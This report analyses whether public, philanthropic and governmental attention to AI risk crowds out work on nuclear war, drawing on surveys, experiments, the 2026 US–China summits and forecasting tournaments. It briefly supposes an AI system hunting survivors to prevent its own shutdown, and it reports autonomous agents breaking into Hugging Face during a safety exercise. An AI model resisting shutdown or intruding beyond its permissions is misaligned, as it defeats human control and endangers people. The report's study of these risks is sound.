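A survey question makes people think about climate change while they answer, whatever else is in the news, whereas a tweet shows what someone chose to bring up. The steady worry in the surveys and the sharp drop in tweets can therefore both be accurate, and the finite pool of attention predicts this combination.

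The calmer tone of the tweets is harder to explain. Different people may have been tweeting. If ordinary worried users switched to the pandemic while campaigners, companies and news outlets kept posting about the climate, the average climate tweet would become less fearful even if nobody had become less afraid. Both Twitter studies control for media coverage, natural disasters and political events, but those controls would not remove this effect.

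The surveys also have a weakness. Evensen and colleagues mainly asked whether climate change was real and serious, and people can keep believing that while worrying about it less. But Sisco and colleagues did ask about worry, and they found no decline either. Surveys are the better guide to what people feel, while social media better shows what they talk about. So there is good evidence for a finite pool of attention but weak evidence for a finite pool of worry.

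Still, there is some evidence that one threat can reduce attention to another. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of stress among young people, calls the evidence mixed and cites work in which worry about the climate fell during armed conflicts. That finding deserves a follow-up because a war is much more like a nuclear crisis than a pandemic is.

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researchers decide who hears about the new threat. Ekinci and Van Lange had 402 British adults read about either COVID-19 or the history of doors. The COVID-19 text made people more anxious but did not change how willing they were to act for the environment, and a companion experiment on helping refugees had the same result. But this was in May 2021, when one more article about COVID-19 can't have told people much they didn't already know.

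### AI extinction and AI's present harms

Within AI, the same dispute is called the distraction argument. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) defines it as the claim that focusing on hypothetical future catastrophes takes attention and resources away from the harm AI does now. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, for example, sees talk of extinction as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies.

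*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. A control group saw no headlines. Everyone else saw five headlines with opening paragraphs, either about AI as an existential threat, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

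The table shows how the extinction stories changed these ratings. The adjusted P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the stories had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
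| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven estimates for present harms is negative. It is also the largest in magnitude and narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance, but the corresponding estimate in the larger third experiment is positive. The results give the distraction argument little support and hint at a small effect in the other direction, with stories about extinction making present harms seem more plausible.

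Hoes told the University of Zurich, in *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of attention to present ones, a more cautious claim than the article's title suggests. Five headlines are also far less exposure than years of news coverage, and participants can rate two dangers highly without giving anything up. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the finding leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' agendas.

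Some evidence comes from 2023, when warnings that AI could cause human extinction suddenly became common. Google searches for well-known critics of present AI harms, and for their organisations, mostly held steady or rose. In a simple regression on search data, more interest in extinction went with fewer searches about copyright but more for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software. Most of the other estimates were close to zero. The regression assumes that nothing except general interest in AI drives both kinds of search, which is hard to believe.

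Funding for work on present harms held up too. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the League a three-year grant of $1.33 million, compared with a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021. The MacArthur Foundation, which was then making its last nuclear grants, also gave the League $500,000. In November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Foundations can take many months to settle a grant, so they may have made some of these decisions before the warnings. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who once accepted the distraction argument, has since said he was wrong about both public opinion and the coalitions that lobby governments.

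It makes sense that worries about the same technology would usually reinforce each other. People who learn of a new way for AI to go wrong rarely conclude that the other ways are less dangerous, and a rule that slows the release of untested systems may help with several of them. The worries conflict when they draw on a fixed budget, or when the remedy for one danger makes another worse. For example, tight central control of AI can prevent misuse but give a few people too much power.

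This reasoning is weaker for nuclear war and AI. Reading that a missile treaty has expired tells people nothing about whether AI is safe, and most measures against one danger do little about the other. Affect generalisation could still link concern about the two, but it would have to work through mood rather than information.

### Polls on nuclear war and AI

Americans were afraid of nuclear war before AI became a major public worry, and they still are. In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked adults to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 55 per cent chose nuclear war, 34 per cent climate change and 26 per cent a pandemic. In another YouGov poll that year, 46 per cent thought the United States was likely to get into a nuclear war within ten years. In 2023, 46 per cent told YouGov they were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human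 race, although at least four other possible causes worried more people.

Survey questions that limit people to two or three answers can make worries appear to compete when they don't. Someone who fears four things has to leave at least one out, so a rise in AI's share can lower the share for nuclear war without anyone fearing nuclear war less. These questions also measure priority, which is different from worry. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 per cent of American voters thought human extinction from AI likely, but only 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues.

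A question that people answer separately for each threat is a better test, especially if pollsters repeat it for years. AP-NORC (2026), a partnership between the Associated Press and a research group at the University of Chicago, has asked Americans since 2019 how much North Korea's nuclear programme concerns them. These are the percentages who chose one of the top two levels of concern:

| Date | Highly concerned |
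|---|---|
| January 2019 | 52% |
| January 2020 | 53% |
| March 2021 | 46% |
| August 2021 | 47% |
| February 2022 | 45% |
| March 2022 | 51% |
| February 2023 | 51% |
| November 2023 | 54% |
| July 2025 | 49% |
| February 2026 | 51% |

Concern about North Korea's nuclear programme has barely changed since early 2023. Over the same years, Americans grew steadily more worried about AI in daily life, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). If fear of AI were pushing out fear of nuclear weapons, one would expect concern about North Korea's programme to have fallen, but there is no sign of that. The comparison is rough, because North Korea's programme is only one part of nuclear risk and much of the worry about AI is about jobs.

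Earlier changes in the series are harder to explain. Concern fell by seven points between January 2020 and March 2021. This would be consistent with a finite pool of worry, with the pandemic displacing other concerns, but North Korea also made less news in that period. In early 2022, concern rose by six points within a month. Russia invaded Ukraine between those two surveys, so fear of Russia may have increased concern about North Korea, but North Korea was also testing missiles in the same weeks.

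The wording of a poll question can affect the results as much as a real change in opinion. YouGov found 41 per cent of Americans concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. That was fewer than the 46 per cent who had said so about AI, even though AI is a technology. A gap of a few points between two differently worded polls therefore can't show that one fear has displaced another.

AI extinction may also have received too little public attention to draw much away from nuclear risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite open letters, summits and the 2023 statement that named AI beside nuclear war. In its surveys of five countries, people ranked AI as a lesser problem than war, climate change and unemployment. When the researchers tested messages on 1,063 people, those about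 existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children did best.

Trippenbach and colleagues contrast this with *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack, which they credit with influencing both opinion and policy. They think it worked because people knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many viewers remembered the bombing of other cities in the Second World War. Extinction caused by AI has no such precedent. Newer films could show whether a burst of nuclear fear affects interest in AI. *Oppenheimer* is a poor test because it came out in July 2023, when AI was already in the news, and its director compared the two technologies in interviews. *A House of Dynamite*, a 2025 film about a missile heading for an American city, would be a better one. Nobody seems to have published a study of AI searches or news coverage around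 the release of either film.

### What the pandemic can tell us about nuclear war and AI

COVID-19 closed schools and workplaces and killed people whom many of the survey respondents knew. News about AI has no such direct effects on people's lives, so it probably affects attention to nuclear war much less than the pandemic affected attention to climate change. A nuclear detonation, by contrast, would dominate the news at least as completely as the pandemic did, and AI risk would probably get little public attention for months.

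The effect may also be stronger in one direction. Evensen and colleagues suggest that concern about climate change lasted through the pandemic because it had become a permanent worry for many people, and that opinions settle as people get used to a subject. People have lived with nuclear weapons since 1945, while most have heard that AI could cause human extinction only since 2023. If familiar worries are harder to displace, a nuclear crisis could reduce fear of AI more easily than an AI scare could reduce fear of nuclear war. None of the studies here tested that.

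### How to test the claim directly

An experiment could settle much of this by randomly assigning about 8,000 adults to read five short news stories about nuclear war, five about an AI catastrophe, a mixture of the two, or, as a control, five about something harmless. Giving the control group something to read would improve on Hoes and Gilardi's design, because it would separate the effect of the subject from the effect of reading the news.

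Everyone would then rate their worry about both threats, in random order. *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, a review of research since the Cold War, found that only 22 articles, or 8 per cent, used validated scales for beliefs about nuclear weapons. Those scales include questions about the chance of nuclear war within ten years, which researchers could adapt for AI. To measure attention, researchers would show people a page of headlines on many subjects and record which ones they opened and how long they read.

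Each participant would also get $10 to divide among a nuclear charity, an AI safety charity, an unrelated charity and their own pocket. The last two options are essential because if people could give only to the nuclear and AI charities, every extra dollar for one would come from the other, and the results would appear to show crowding out even if there were none.

If people have a finite pool of worry, those who read about nuclear war would fear AI less than the control group does. If only their attention is finite, they would open fewer stories about AI but fear it just as much. If affect generalises from one threat to the other, they would fear AI more. The donations would test whether the two causes compete, by showing whether extra gifts to the nuclear charity came from the AI charity or from money people would otherwise have kept.

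The experiment would have to be large because the effects are likely to be small. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers need about 1,570 people in each group, or 6,300 in all. Recruiting 8,000 would let them repeat the questions two weeks later even if a fifth of the participants dropped out. They should also ask a standing panel the same questions, and repeat them within days of the next nuclear crisis or serious AI accident, because reading five news stories can't cause the same fear as a real event.

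## Do the two causes compete for policymakers and experts, or help each other?

Officials' time and trained specialists are harder to increase than money, so work on AI risk could take both from nuclear work even if both budgets grew. There is little evidence that this has happened. The nuclear workforce's problems began before AI risk became a competing cause, and arms control made no progress at the US–China summits of 2026 because China would not negotiate. There are also good reasons to expect the causes to help each other, because AI could make nuclear war more likely and some skills that reduce one danger are useful against the other.

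A foundation that doubles its budget can pay for twice as many grants within a year, but a president's time is fixed, and it takes years to train someone to inspect missile bases or draft a treaty. Xi and Trump spent less than two hours in direct meetings, excluding ceremonies, when Xi visited Washington in September 2026, according to Ryan Hass of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese leader Xi's US visit delivers few breakthroughs* (2026). Their subjects included trade, Taiwan, the war in Iran and AI.

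### Who is leaving nuclear work, and why

In an essay that grew out of a July 2025 workshop at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, Gross attributes the decline in nuclear expertise partly to funding shifting to AI, pandemics and climate change, and partly to a feedback loop that has nothing to do with AI. Arms control treaties gave inspectors, analysts and diplomats regular work, which trained their successors. Now that New START has expired, the veterans will retire with fewer people to teach, and whoever negotiates the next treaty will have less experience to draw on.

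The essay gives figures for philanthropy but none for jobs, fellowships or people who moved to AI. It also exaggerates how far nuclear worries have faded. Gross writes that serious concern about North Korea's arsenal has all but disappeared outside specialist circles, but about half of Americans still tell AP-NORC that they are highly concerned about it. The claim is better supported for governments. The Clinton and Bush administrations spent years trying to keep North Korea from getting the bomb, and their successors came to treat its arsenal as a given. Much of that change came well before AI became a top priority.

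Better numbers exist for the people who run and guard the American weapons complex. *Securing the Future* (McAllister, 2026) reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's warheads, calculated in 2020 that it would need 2,369 staff by 2026. In its 2026 budget request, the agency aimed for only 2,003, about 15 per cent fewer. Around 62,000 people work for the agency, its laboratories and its plants, most of them as contractors. About 18 per cent could retire now, and more than half have spent under five years at their site. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, call the shortage of mid-career staff an "age bathtub".

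The explanations McAllister collects are mostly ordinary, such as limits on pay, shabby offices, slow security clearances and the wish to work from home, but they also include moral doubts about the weapons. Experienced civilians also left during the government's job cuts in 2025. McAllister does not list AI safety organisations among the causes, although they would be unlikely to recruit many guards or plant engineers.

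The AI industry adds to the strain indirectly. Data centres need so much electricity that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have signed agreements on nuclear power, and new or reopened plants need security staff. These plants will compete with the weapons complex for some of the same people, especially the already scarce and expensive specialists who protect industrial control systems from hackers. This competition comes from companies that build and use AI, so cutting foundation funding for AI safety would not relieve it.

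For policy specialists, the closest thing to a test comes from the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, a joint fund that Carnegie launched with Longview and others. Its first call drew nearly 500 applications for 12 awards, or about one award for every forty applications. If AI had drained the field of experts, we would expect too few applicants and unspent money. Many of the proposals may have been weak, and many may have come from established groups looking for a new donor, so the figure can't measure the supply of talent. But it suggests that nuclear specialists who leave for AI are often leaving a field that lacked the money for another post.

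People also move from AI to nuclear work. Matthew Gentzel, who helps manage Longview's nuclear fund, was previously a policy researcher with OpenAI and a research director at the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. But one career proves very little. A proper study, which nobody seems to have published, would follow everyone who held a nuclear policy fellowship in, say, 2012 and in 2020, record what they worked on five years later, and do the same for a field such as biosecurity.

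### Did AI displace arms control at the 2026 summits?

The Washington summit of September 2026 looks at first like a case of AI displacing nuclear risk, because it produced an agreement on AI and none on nuclear arms. The two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their official texts on AI, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical. The American fact sheet has one line on Trump's wish for three-way arms control talks with China and Russia. China's account of the meeting did not mention arms control, according to the Russian-language news outlet RTVI.

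AI could have displaced an arms control agreement only if the leaders might otherwise have reached one, and they were not close to doing so. McKeon and Melamed point out in *Engaging China to Reduce Nuclear Risks* that the United States and China have almost no tradition of talks on strategic issues, and that China has repeatedly rejected a three-way process because its arsenal is so much smaller. A Chinese spokesman called the demand "unreasonable and unrealistic". Russia objected that Britain and France would have to join too.

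After the May summit in Beijing, four months before the AI agreement, Trump claimed that he and Xi had a very good understanding on denuclearisation. But the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* reports that the Chinese foreign minister left nuclear arms control out of his statement. The nuclear result was therefore the same with and without an AI agreement. In September the two sides also agreed on a memorandum about crisis communication between their armed forces, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Quảng Ninh, so the meeting had room for another security subject.

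Below the presidents, the two subjects did not obviously compete for the same officials. Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, presented the American plans for the AI dialogue, while the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, raised denuclearisation in a call with his Chinese counterpart. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) reports that China's account of the call again left out denuclearisation. Without AI, an overstretched State Department might still have had more time for nuclear weapons, but the extra time would not have changed China's answer.

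The two subjects began to overlap in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That would include a nuclear strike. Xi had reached a narrower understanding with President Biden in November 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. So China has twice been willing to discuss a nuclear question when it came up as a question about AI, while refusing to discuss the size of its arsenal. The State Council Information Office's 2025 white paper on arms control, available on the Chinese Foreign Ministry's website, also covers both subjects, including the growing military use of new technologies and the lack of international rules for them.

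So far, the talks have produced promises of more discussion on AI and nuclear arms, but no binding limits on either. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the understanding on human involvement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. By mid-November, Bessent had not said whether the incident channel was working. David Sacks, an Asia specialist writing in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Limits of Trump and Xi's Photo-Op Summit* (2026), saw no progress on regulating AI. The AI talks could seriously compete with arms control if they one day require months of a president's attention while an arms control negotiation is also under way.

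### How AI could make nuclear war more likely

The argument that the two causes help each other starts with the systems governments use to detect an attack and order a response. Sensors pick up a possible launch, analysts judge whether it is real, advisers brief the leader, the leader decides, and crews carry out the order. AI could be used at any of these steps. In July 2025 a writer for the podcast Angry Planet interviewed about a dozen nuclear specialists at a meeting in Chicago. They were convinced that militaries would combine AI with nuclear weapons and had probably started. The year before, the general in charge of American nuclear weapons had said his forces needed AI.

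In Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, Mallory Stewart, who ran arms control and verification at the State Department under President Biden, warns that an AI system might make the decision itself, be open to a cyberattack, or hallucinate, which means producing false information that looks sound. The Nobel laureates at the meeting asked nuclear states to strengthen human control, require at least two people for any decision to use nuclear weapons, and give leaders more time.

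AI could lengthen or shorten that time. Suppose a leader has twenty minutes between a warning and the first explosion, and analysts need ten minutes to check the warning. If software could check it in two, the leader would have eighteen minutes to think instead of ten. But if the enemy's forces also use AI to plan and strike faster, the warning may arrive later, or the leader's advisers may insist on acting sooner. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so they can act before an adversary can, and that commanders under pressure may come to rely on its recommendations.

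Liao also said that researchers still lack concrete scenarios showing how an AI error would start or escalate a war. This gap weakens confident claims about the danger. It also suggests that nuclear and AI experts could usefully write such scenarios together, because a believable one requires both someone who knows how warning systems and chains of command operate and someone who knows how AI systems fail.

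A broader danger is that if AI took over much of scientific research, military technology might advance faster than governments could follow. The political scientist James Fearon argued that war is so wasteful that rivals should nearly always prefer some bargain, and that rational states fight mainly because they can't trust each other to keep a bargain or because they have secrets that stop them from finding one. Rapid progress in AI would worsen both problems. States keep their promises partly because they expect to be punished later for breaking them, so a government that thinks its rival will soon be able to escape punishment has less reason to hold off attacking. Secrets would also matter more, because a state with a hidden military advantage can't easily demonstrate it, even on a small scale, without helping its rival prepare, and a rival that wrongly suspects such an advantage may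 panic.

Leaders may also misjudge the situation, because nobody will have lived through anything like it. National pride could rule out compromises that would leave everyone better off, such as giving an international body some authority over AI.

A government has reason to worry even if it doesn't know whether AI will raise or lower the risk of nuclear war. Suppose the risk is 0.5 per cent a year, and AI is equally likely to cut it tenfold or raise it tenfold. The average of 0.05 per cent and 5 per cent is about 2.5 per cent, five times the starting figure, because a small risk can rise much further than it can fall. The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that both outcomes are equally likely. AI could also help people monitor agreements and find bargains, and if it were much more likely to lower the risk than raise it, the average could fall below 0.5 per cent.

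One response is to explain these dangers to leaders early, and to work out how rival states could share the benefits of AI, and some of the power it brings, before any of them feels cornered. Only a handful of officials make nuclear decisions, so explaining the dangers to them may work better than the public information campaigns that sceptics cite, which have to reach millions of people and often fail to change behaviour. Longview runs its nuclear fund on the same premise, that a small circle of decision-makers and advisers shapes policy. People who already know how to reach that circle could also present arguments about AI to it.

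Preventing war between great powers also serves both causes. Such a war is the most likely way for a nuclear exchange to begin, and it would probably end any cooperation on AI between the two sides. It would also push armed forces to hand decisions to machines that no one had tested properly. A diplomat who calms a crisis over Taiwan therefore reduces both nuclear risk and AI risk, and it makes little sense to credit that work to only one cause.

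### Skills that carry over

The AI incident channel deals with the problem of convincing a rival that an accident was not an attack, which nuclear diplomats know well. In July 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. The researcher Christopher LaRoche asked in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists what would happen if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure instead. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that he thought it unclear how either government could assure the other that it had not ordered the intrusion. He considers a hotline a step in the right direction.

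Experience with nuclear crises can help with the practical questions of setting up a US-China channel for AI incidents. An investor, Stephen Wu, told AFP that much depends on whether the text of the agreement defines an incident and on who is at each end of the channel. The technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree with the other on how serious an incident must be before they share it. He expects the channel to need technical staff, perhaps from existing AI safety institutions. The channel would effectively be a nuclear hotline if an incident touched nuclear command systems, and Melanie Sisson of Brookings says word of such an incident should reach both leaders quickly.

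Unofficial diplomacy carries over from nuclear risk to AI even more easily. Private experts meet their foreign counterparts in Track 2 dialogues, and officials join them unofficially in Track 1.5 dialogues. Longview funds both because they keep people talking when governments have stopped. They matter most between countries with few official talks, such as the United States and China. Once participants trust one another, they can add AI to the programme with little extra effort, although every session on AI takes time they could have spent on nuclear weapons.

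Verification skills transfer less completely from nuclear weapons to AI. Nuclear inspectors learned to check a rival's promises without seeing more of its secrets than necessary, and AI inspectors would need to do the same. But inspectors can count missiles, whereas a developer can copy software in minutes and improve it between visits. Stewart told Angry Planet that nuclear weapons programmes change but the weapon's underlying capacity does not, while AI itself keeps evolving. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future, so demand for AI inspectors may stay low for years, whatever their skills.

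Transferable skills can also hurt the nuclear field. The more useful a nuclear negotiator is to an AI organisation, the more easily it can hire her away, particularly if it pays better. Whether the nuclear field loses by this depends on whether it is short of people or short of money. If it had money for her post but nobody else who could fill it, her departure is a loss. If her grant was about to end, the AI job keeps her skills in use, and she can return when nuclear work has money again.

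### The 2023 statement and its critics

In May 2023 the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that hundreds of leading figures in AI signed. It called for the world to prioritize reducing the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The statement included no policy and no account of how AI might kill everyone, so people who disagreed about both could sign it.

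The comparison gave AI risk a familiar scale. Officials who might dismiss talk of runaway machines as science fiction knew that governments have ministries, treaties and emergency plans for the other two dangers, and the statement implied that AI deserved similar treatment. It also reminded readers of nuclear war without playing down that danger. It is doubtful that the statement helped nuclear work in return. MacArthur made its last nuclear grants that year, and no large donor took its place.

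The main objection to the comparison appeared in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and on the website of Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC). CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* argues that equating AI with the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack relies on a crude picture from the early Cold War. Researchers later learned that nuclear war would also do slow, unpredictable damage through the cascading failures of a nuclear winter. According to the article, AI is more like this slower damage, because it already spreads disinformation, deepens political divisions and weakens people's shared sense of what is real. The article warns that all-or-nothing thinking drove some of the most dangerous dynamics of the nuclear arms race and could do so again.

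Defenders of the statement can answer that it compares how much the dangers matter, not how they work. Its other example, pandemics, supports this reading, because a pandemic spreads over months and does damage by disrupting hospitals, supply chains and politics as well as through the disease itself. Comparing AI to nuclear winter also doesn't make AI less of a priority. In a large nuclear war, famine could kill more people than the explosions, so a danger that resembled nuclear winter would belong on the same list as nuclear war.

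This answer is enough to defend the sentence itself, but people usually go on to draw policies from the analogy. The US Department of Energy has called AI "the next Manhattan Project" and promised that the United States will win, while the columnist Thomas Friedman wants America and China to regulate AI as the world once regulated nuclear weapons. Angry Planet reports both, and Stewart thinks the metaphor is faulty. Comparing AI to the bomb can evidently encourage a race as easily as a treaty. The 2023 statement is not responsible for the Department of Energy's slogan, which compares AI to building the bomb rather than to the harm the bomb does. Still, the critics have a good reason to want more precise comparisons, because a hotline is worth copying from nuclear policy, while a treaty that counts weapons may not be.

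### Do joint projects add to nuclear work or relabel it?

Longview and Carnegie both fund work on the overlap between the causes. Such a project adds to nuclear work if it brings in money or people the field would not otherwise have had. If the same researchers continue their existing work under a title that mentions AI, only the label has changed. Those researchers might also drop one nuclear subject for another, in which case the field's total staff and funding would stay the same even though some subjects received less attention.

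Imagine a think tank with five nuclear researchers and a budget of $1 million. If an AI donor gives it $400,000 to study AI in early warning and it hires two more people, the field has grown. If the think tank has just lost a $400,000 grant, the new money saves two jobs, which is also a gain even though the staff stays the same size. But if its existing nuclear donor asks it to spend $400,000 of the original $1 million on AI, only three people are left for treaties, North Korea and other nuclear topics. Carnegie's grant for training people in both nuclear policy and AI is closest to this last case, since Carnegie is a nuclear funder. The grant would count as an addition only if interest in AI led Carnegie to give more than it otherwise would have, and we can't tell that from its published grant lists.

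The best precedent is the arms control scholars who kept their funding after the Cold War by turning to nonproliferation, while the broader field shrank. They were responding to a real danger, created by the collapse of the Soviet Union, that weapons material would reach new states or armed groups. Gross concludes that experts survive by connecting their knowledge to problems that already worry decision-makers.

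Gross gives no figures on what the field stopped doing in those years, so the precedent is better evidence that experts stayed in the field than that they kept studying its older subjects. This matters now because the limits on American and Russian warheads are gone, and somebody will eventually have to negotiate new ones. If every nuclear scholar had moved to nonproliferation in the 1990s, nobody with recent experience would have been available to help write New START in 2010. AI could draw people away from the same kind of work today, since it is clearly relevant to early warning and targeting but much less so to how many warheads a submarine may carry.

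Longview's nuclear fund guards against this by also paying for research on what arms control could look like after New START. Other donors could fund an extra post whenever they ask a nuclear group to work on AI, then ask a year later how much time its staff still spend on treaties.

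## How should a funder choose between reducing nuclear risk and reducing AI risk?

Most forecasters who have compared the two risks think AI is more likely than nuclear war to cause human extinction. But AI safety gets many times more philanthropic money, so the next dollar could still do more good if spent on reducing nuclear risk. The better choice depends on assumptions that are hard to check, especially how much risk a grant removes and how soon AGI will arrive.

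### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Funders often compare causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is how much harm a problem could cause, tractability is how much of it extra work would solve, and neglectedness is how little money and effort it already gets. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, uses these criteria in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* to judge how much good one more person could do. It calls tractability "solvability" and defines it as the share of a problem that people could expect to solve by doubling the resources they devote to it.

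A doubling costs far more in a large field than in a small one. Doubling $40 million of nuclear philanthropy takes another $40 million, while doubling $1 billion of AI philanthropy takes another $1 billion. If every doubling removes the same share of the risk, the marginal value of money follows a simple rule:

good done by the next dollar = constant × risk × tractability ÷ spending

A cause can therefore deserve more money in total and still be the worse place for the next dollar. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced an example. Its 169 participants, who were experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions about world events over a year or two), said how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the major risks, and $50 billion if nobody had yet spent anything. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters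 gave the largest share of the $10,000 to AI but the largest share of the $50 billion to nuclear risk. Hadshar suggests that they thought AI was underfunded at the margin, although nuclear risk should still get more overall.

The rule works badly for projects that achieve nothing until they are finished. With a treaty, for example, the whole reduction in risk may come from the last million dollars spent.

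### Estimates of the two risks

The tournament also gives the most systematic comparison of the risks themselves. Participants wrote out their reasons, argued in teams and could revise their forecasts. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left. The expert figures below are from AI specialists for AI risk and nuclear specialists for nuclear risk. All the tournament figures are medians. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report them along with earlier estimates.

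Ord's figures are his own judgments, from his book *The Precipice* (2020). They cover existential catastrophe over the next century, not extinction alone. The 2008 figures come from an informal survey by Sandberg and Bostrom.

| Estimate | Outcome | AI | Nuclear | AI ÷ nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 4% | 0.5 |
| Experts, 2022 | Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 8% | 1.5 |
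| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% | 5 |
| Experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.55% | 5.5 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Extinction by 2100 | 5% | 1% | 5 |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 10% | 0.1% | 100 |

In the forecasts, AI is little or no more likely than nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe, but clearly more likely to cause extinction. Dividing the superforecasters' medians implies that roughly one nuclear catastrophe in 54 would end in extinction, compared with one AI catastrophe in six. The superforecasters noted that a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and that people on remote islands or the Arctic tundra would be unlikely targets. An AI system trying to prevent anyone from switching it off might have a reason to pursue the survivors, although some participants doubted that it would.

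Experts gave extinction figures seven or eight times higher than the superforecasters did for both risks, but both groups rated AI about five times as dangerous as nuclear weapons, so the ratio looks more reliable than the individual estimates. But Ord's ratio is about 100, twenty times theirs, and he warns that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. If both were wrong by that much in opposite directions, his ratio could be as low as 11 or as high as 900. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a 2020 review, considers even that margin too confident and notes that Ord never says exactly which AI disasters his 10 per cent covers.

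### The yearly chance of nuclear war

Surveys of nuclear risk cover different periods, so their estimates are easier to compare as yearly chances. If the chance over *n* years is *p*, and each year is equally dangerous, the yearly chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*n*). In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) collected earlier surveys and ran the largest so far, with 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters.

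| Who and when | Event | Median chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| 79 security experts, 2005 | A nuclear attack | 2.2% |
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Use of nuclear weapons in combat | 0.68% |
| 50 security experts, 2015 | A nuclear war deadlier than the Second World War | 0.2% or 0.45% |
| 110 experts, 2024 | At least 10 million deaths | about 0.26% |
| 41 superforecasters, 2024 | At least 10 million deaths | about 0.05% |
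| Tournament experts, 2022 | Deaths of over 10% of humanity | about 0.12% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Deaths of over 10% of humanity | about 0.06% |

The 2015 poll has two values because Williams and colleagues describe its result as both 5 per cent over 25 years and 6.8 per cent by 2030. The 2024 values are converted from the survey's medians of 5 per cent and 1 per cent by 2045.

Much of the apparent disagreement between estimates comes from the size of the event they cover, since the use of one bomb is far more likely than a war that kills hundreds of millions. But some of the estimates are inconsistent. In 2022 superforecasters gave a 1.83 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, by 2050. In 2024 a different group of superforecasters gave only a 1 per cent chance that they would kill at least 10 million by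 2045. The second forecast covered about seven fewer years, but its death threshold was one-eightieth as high, so its probability should be much higher. A twofold or threefold difference between such estimates therefore probably means very little.

### How much the older figures can bear

AI has advanced faster than the tournament's participants expected. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute checked their predictions on three AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given the progress that occurred a 9.7 per cent chance, and experts had given it 24.6 per cent. AI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025; superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance of happening by then.

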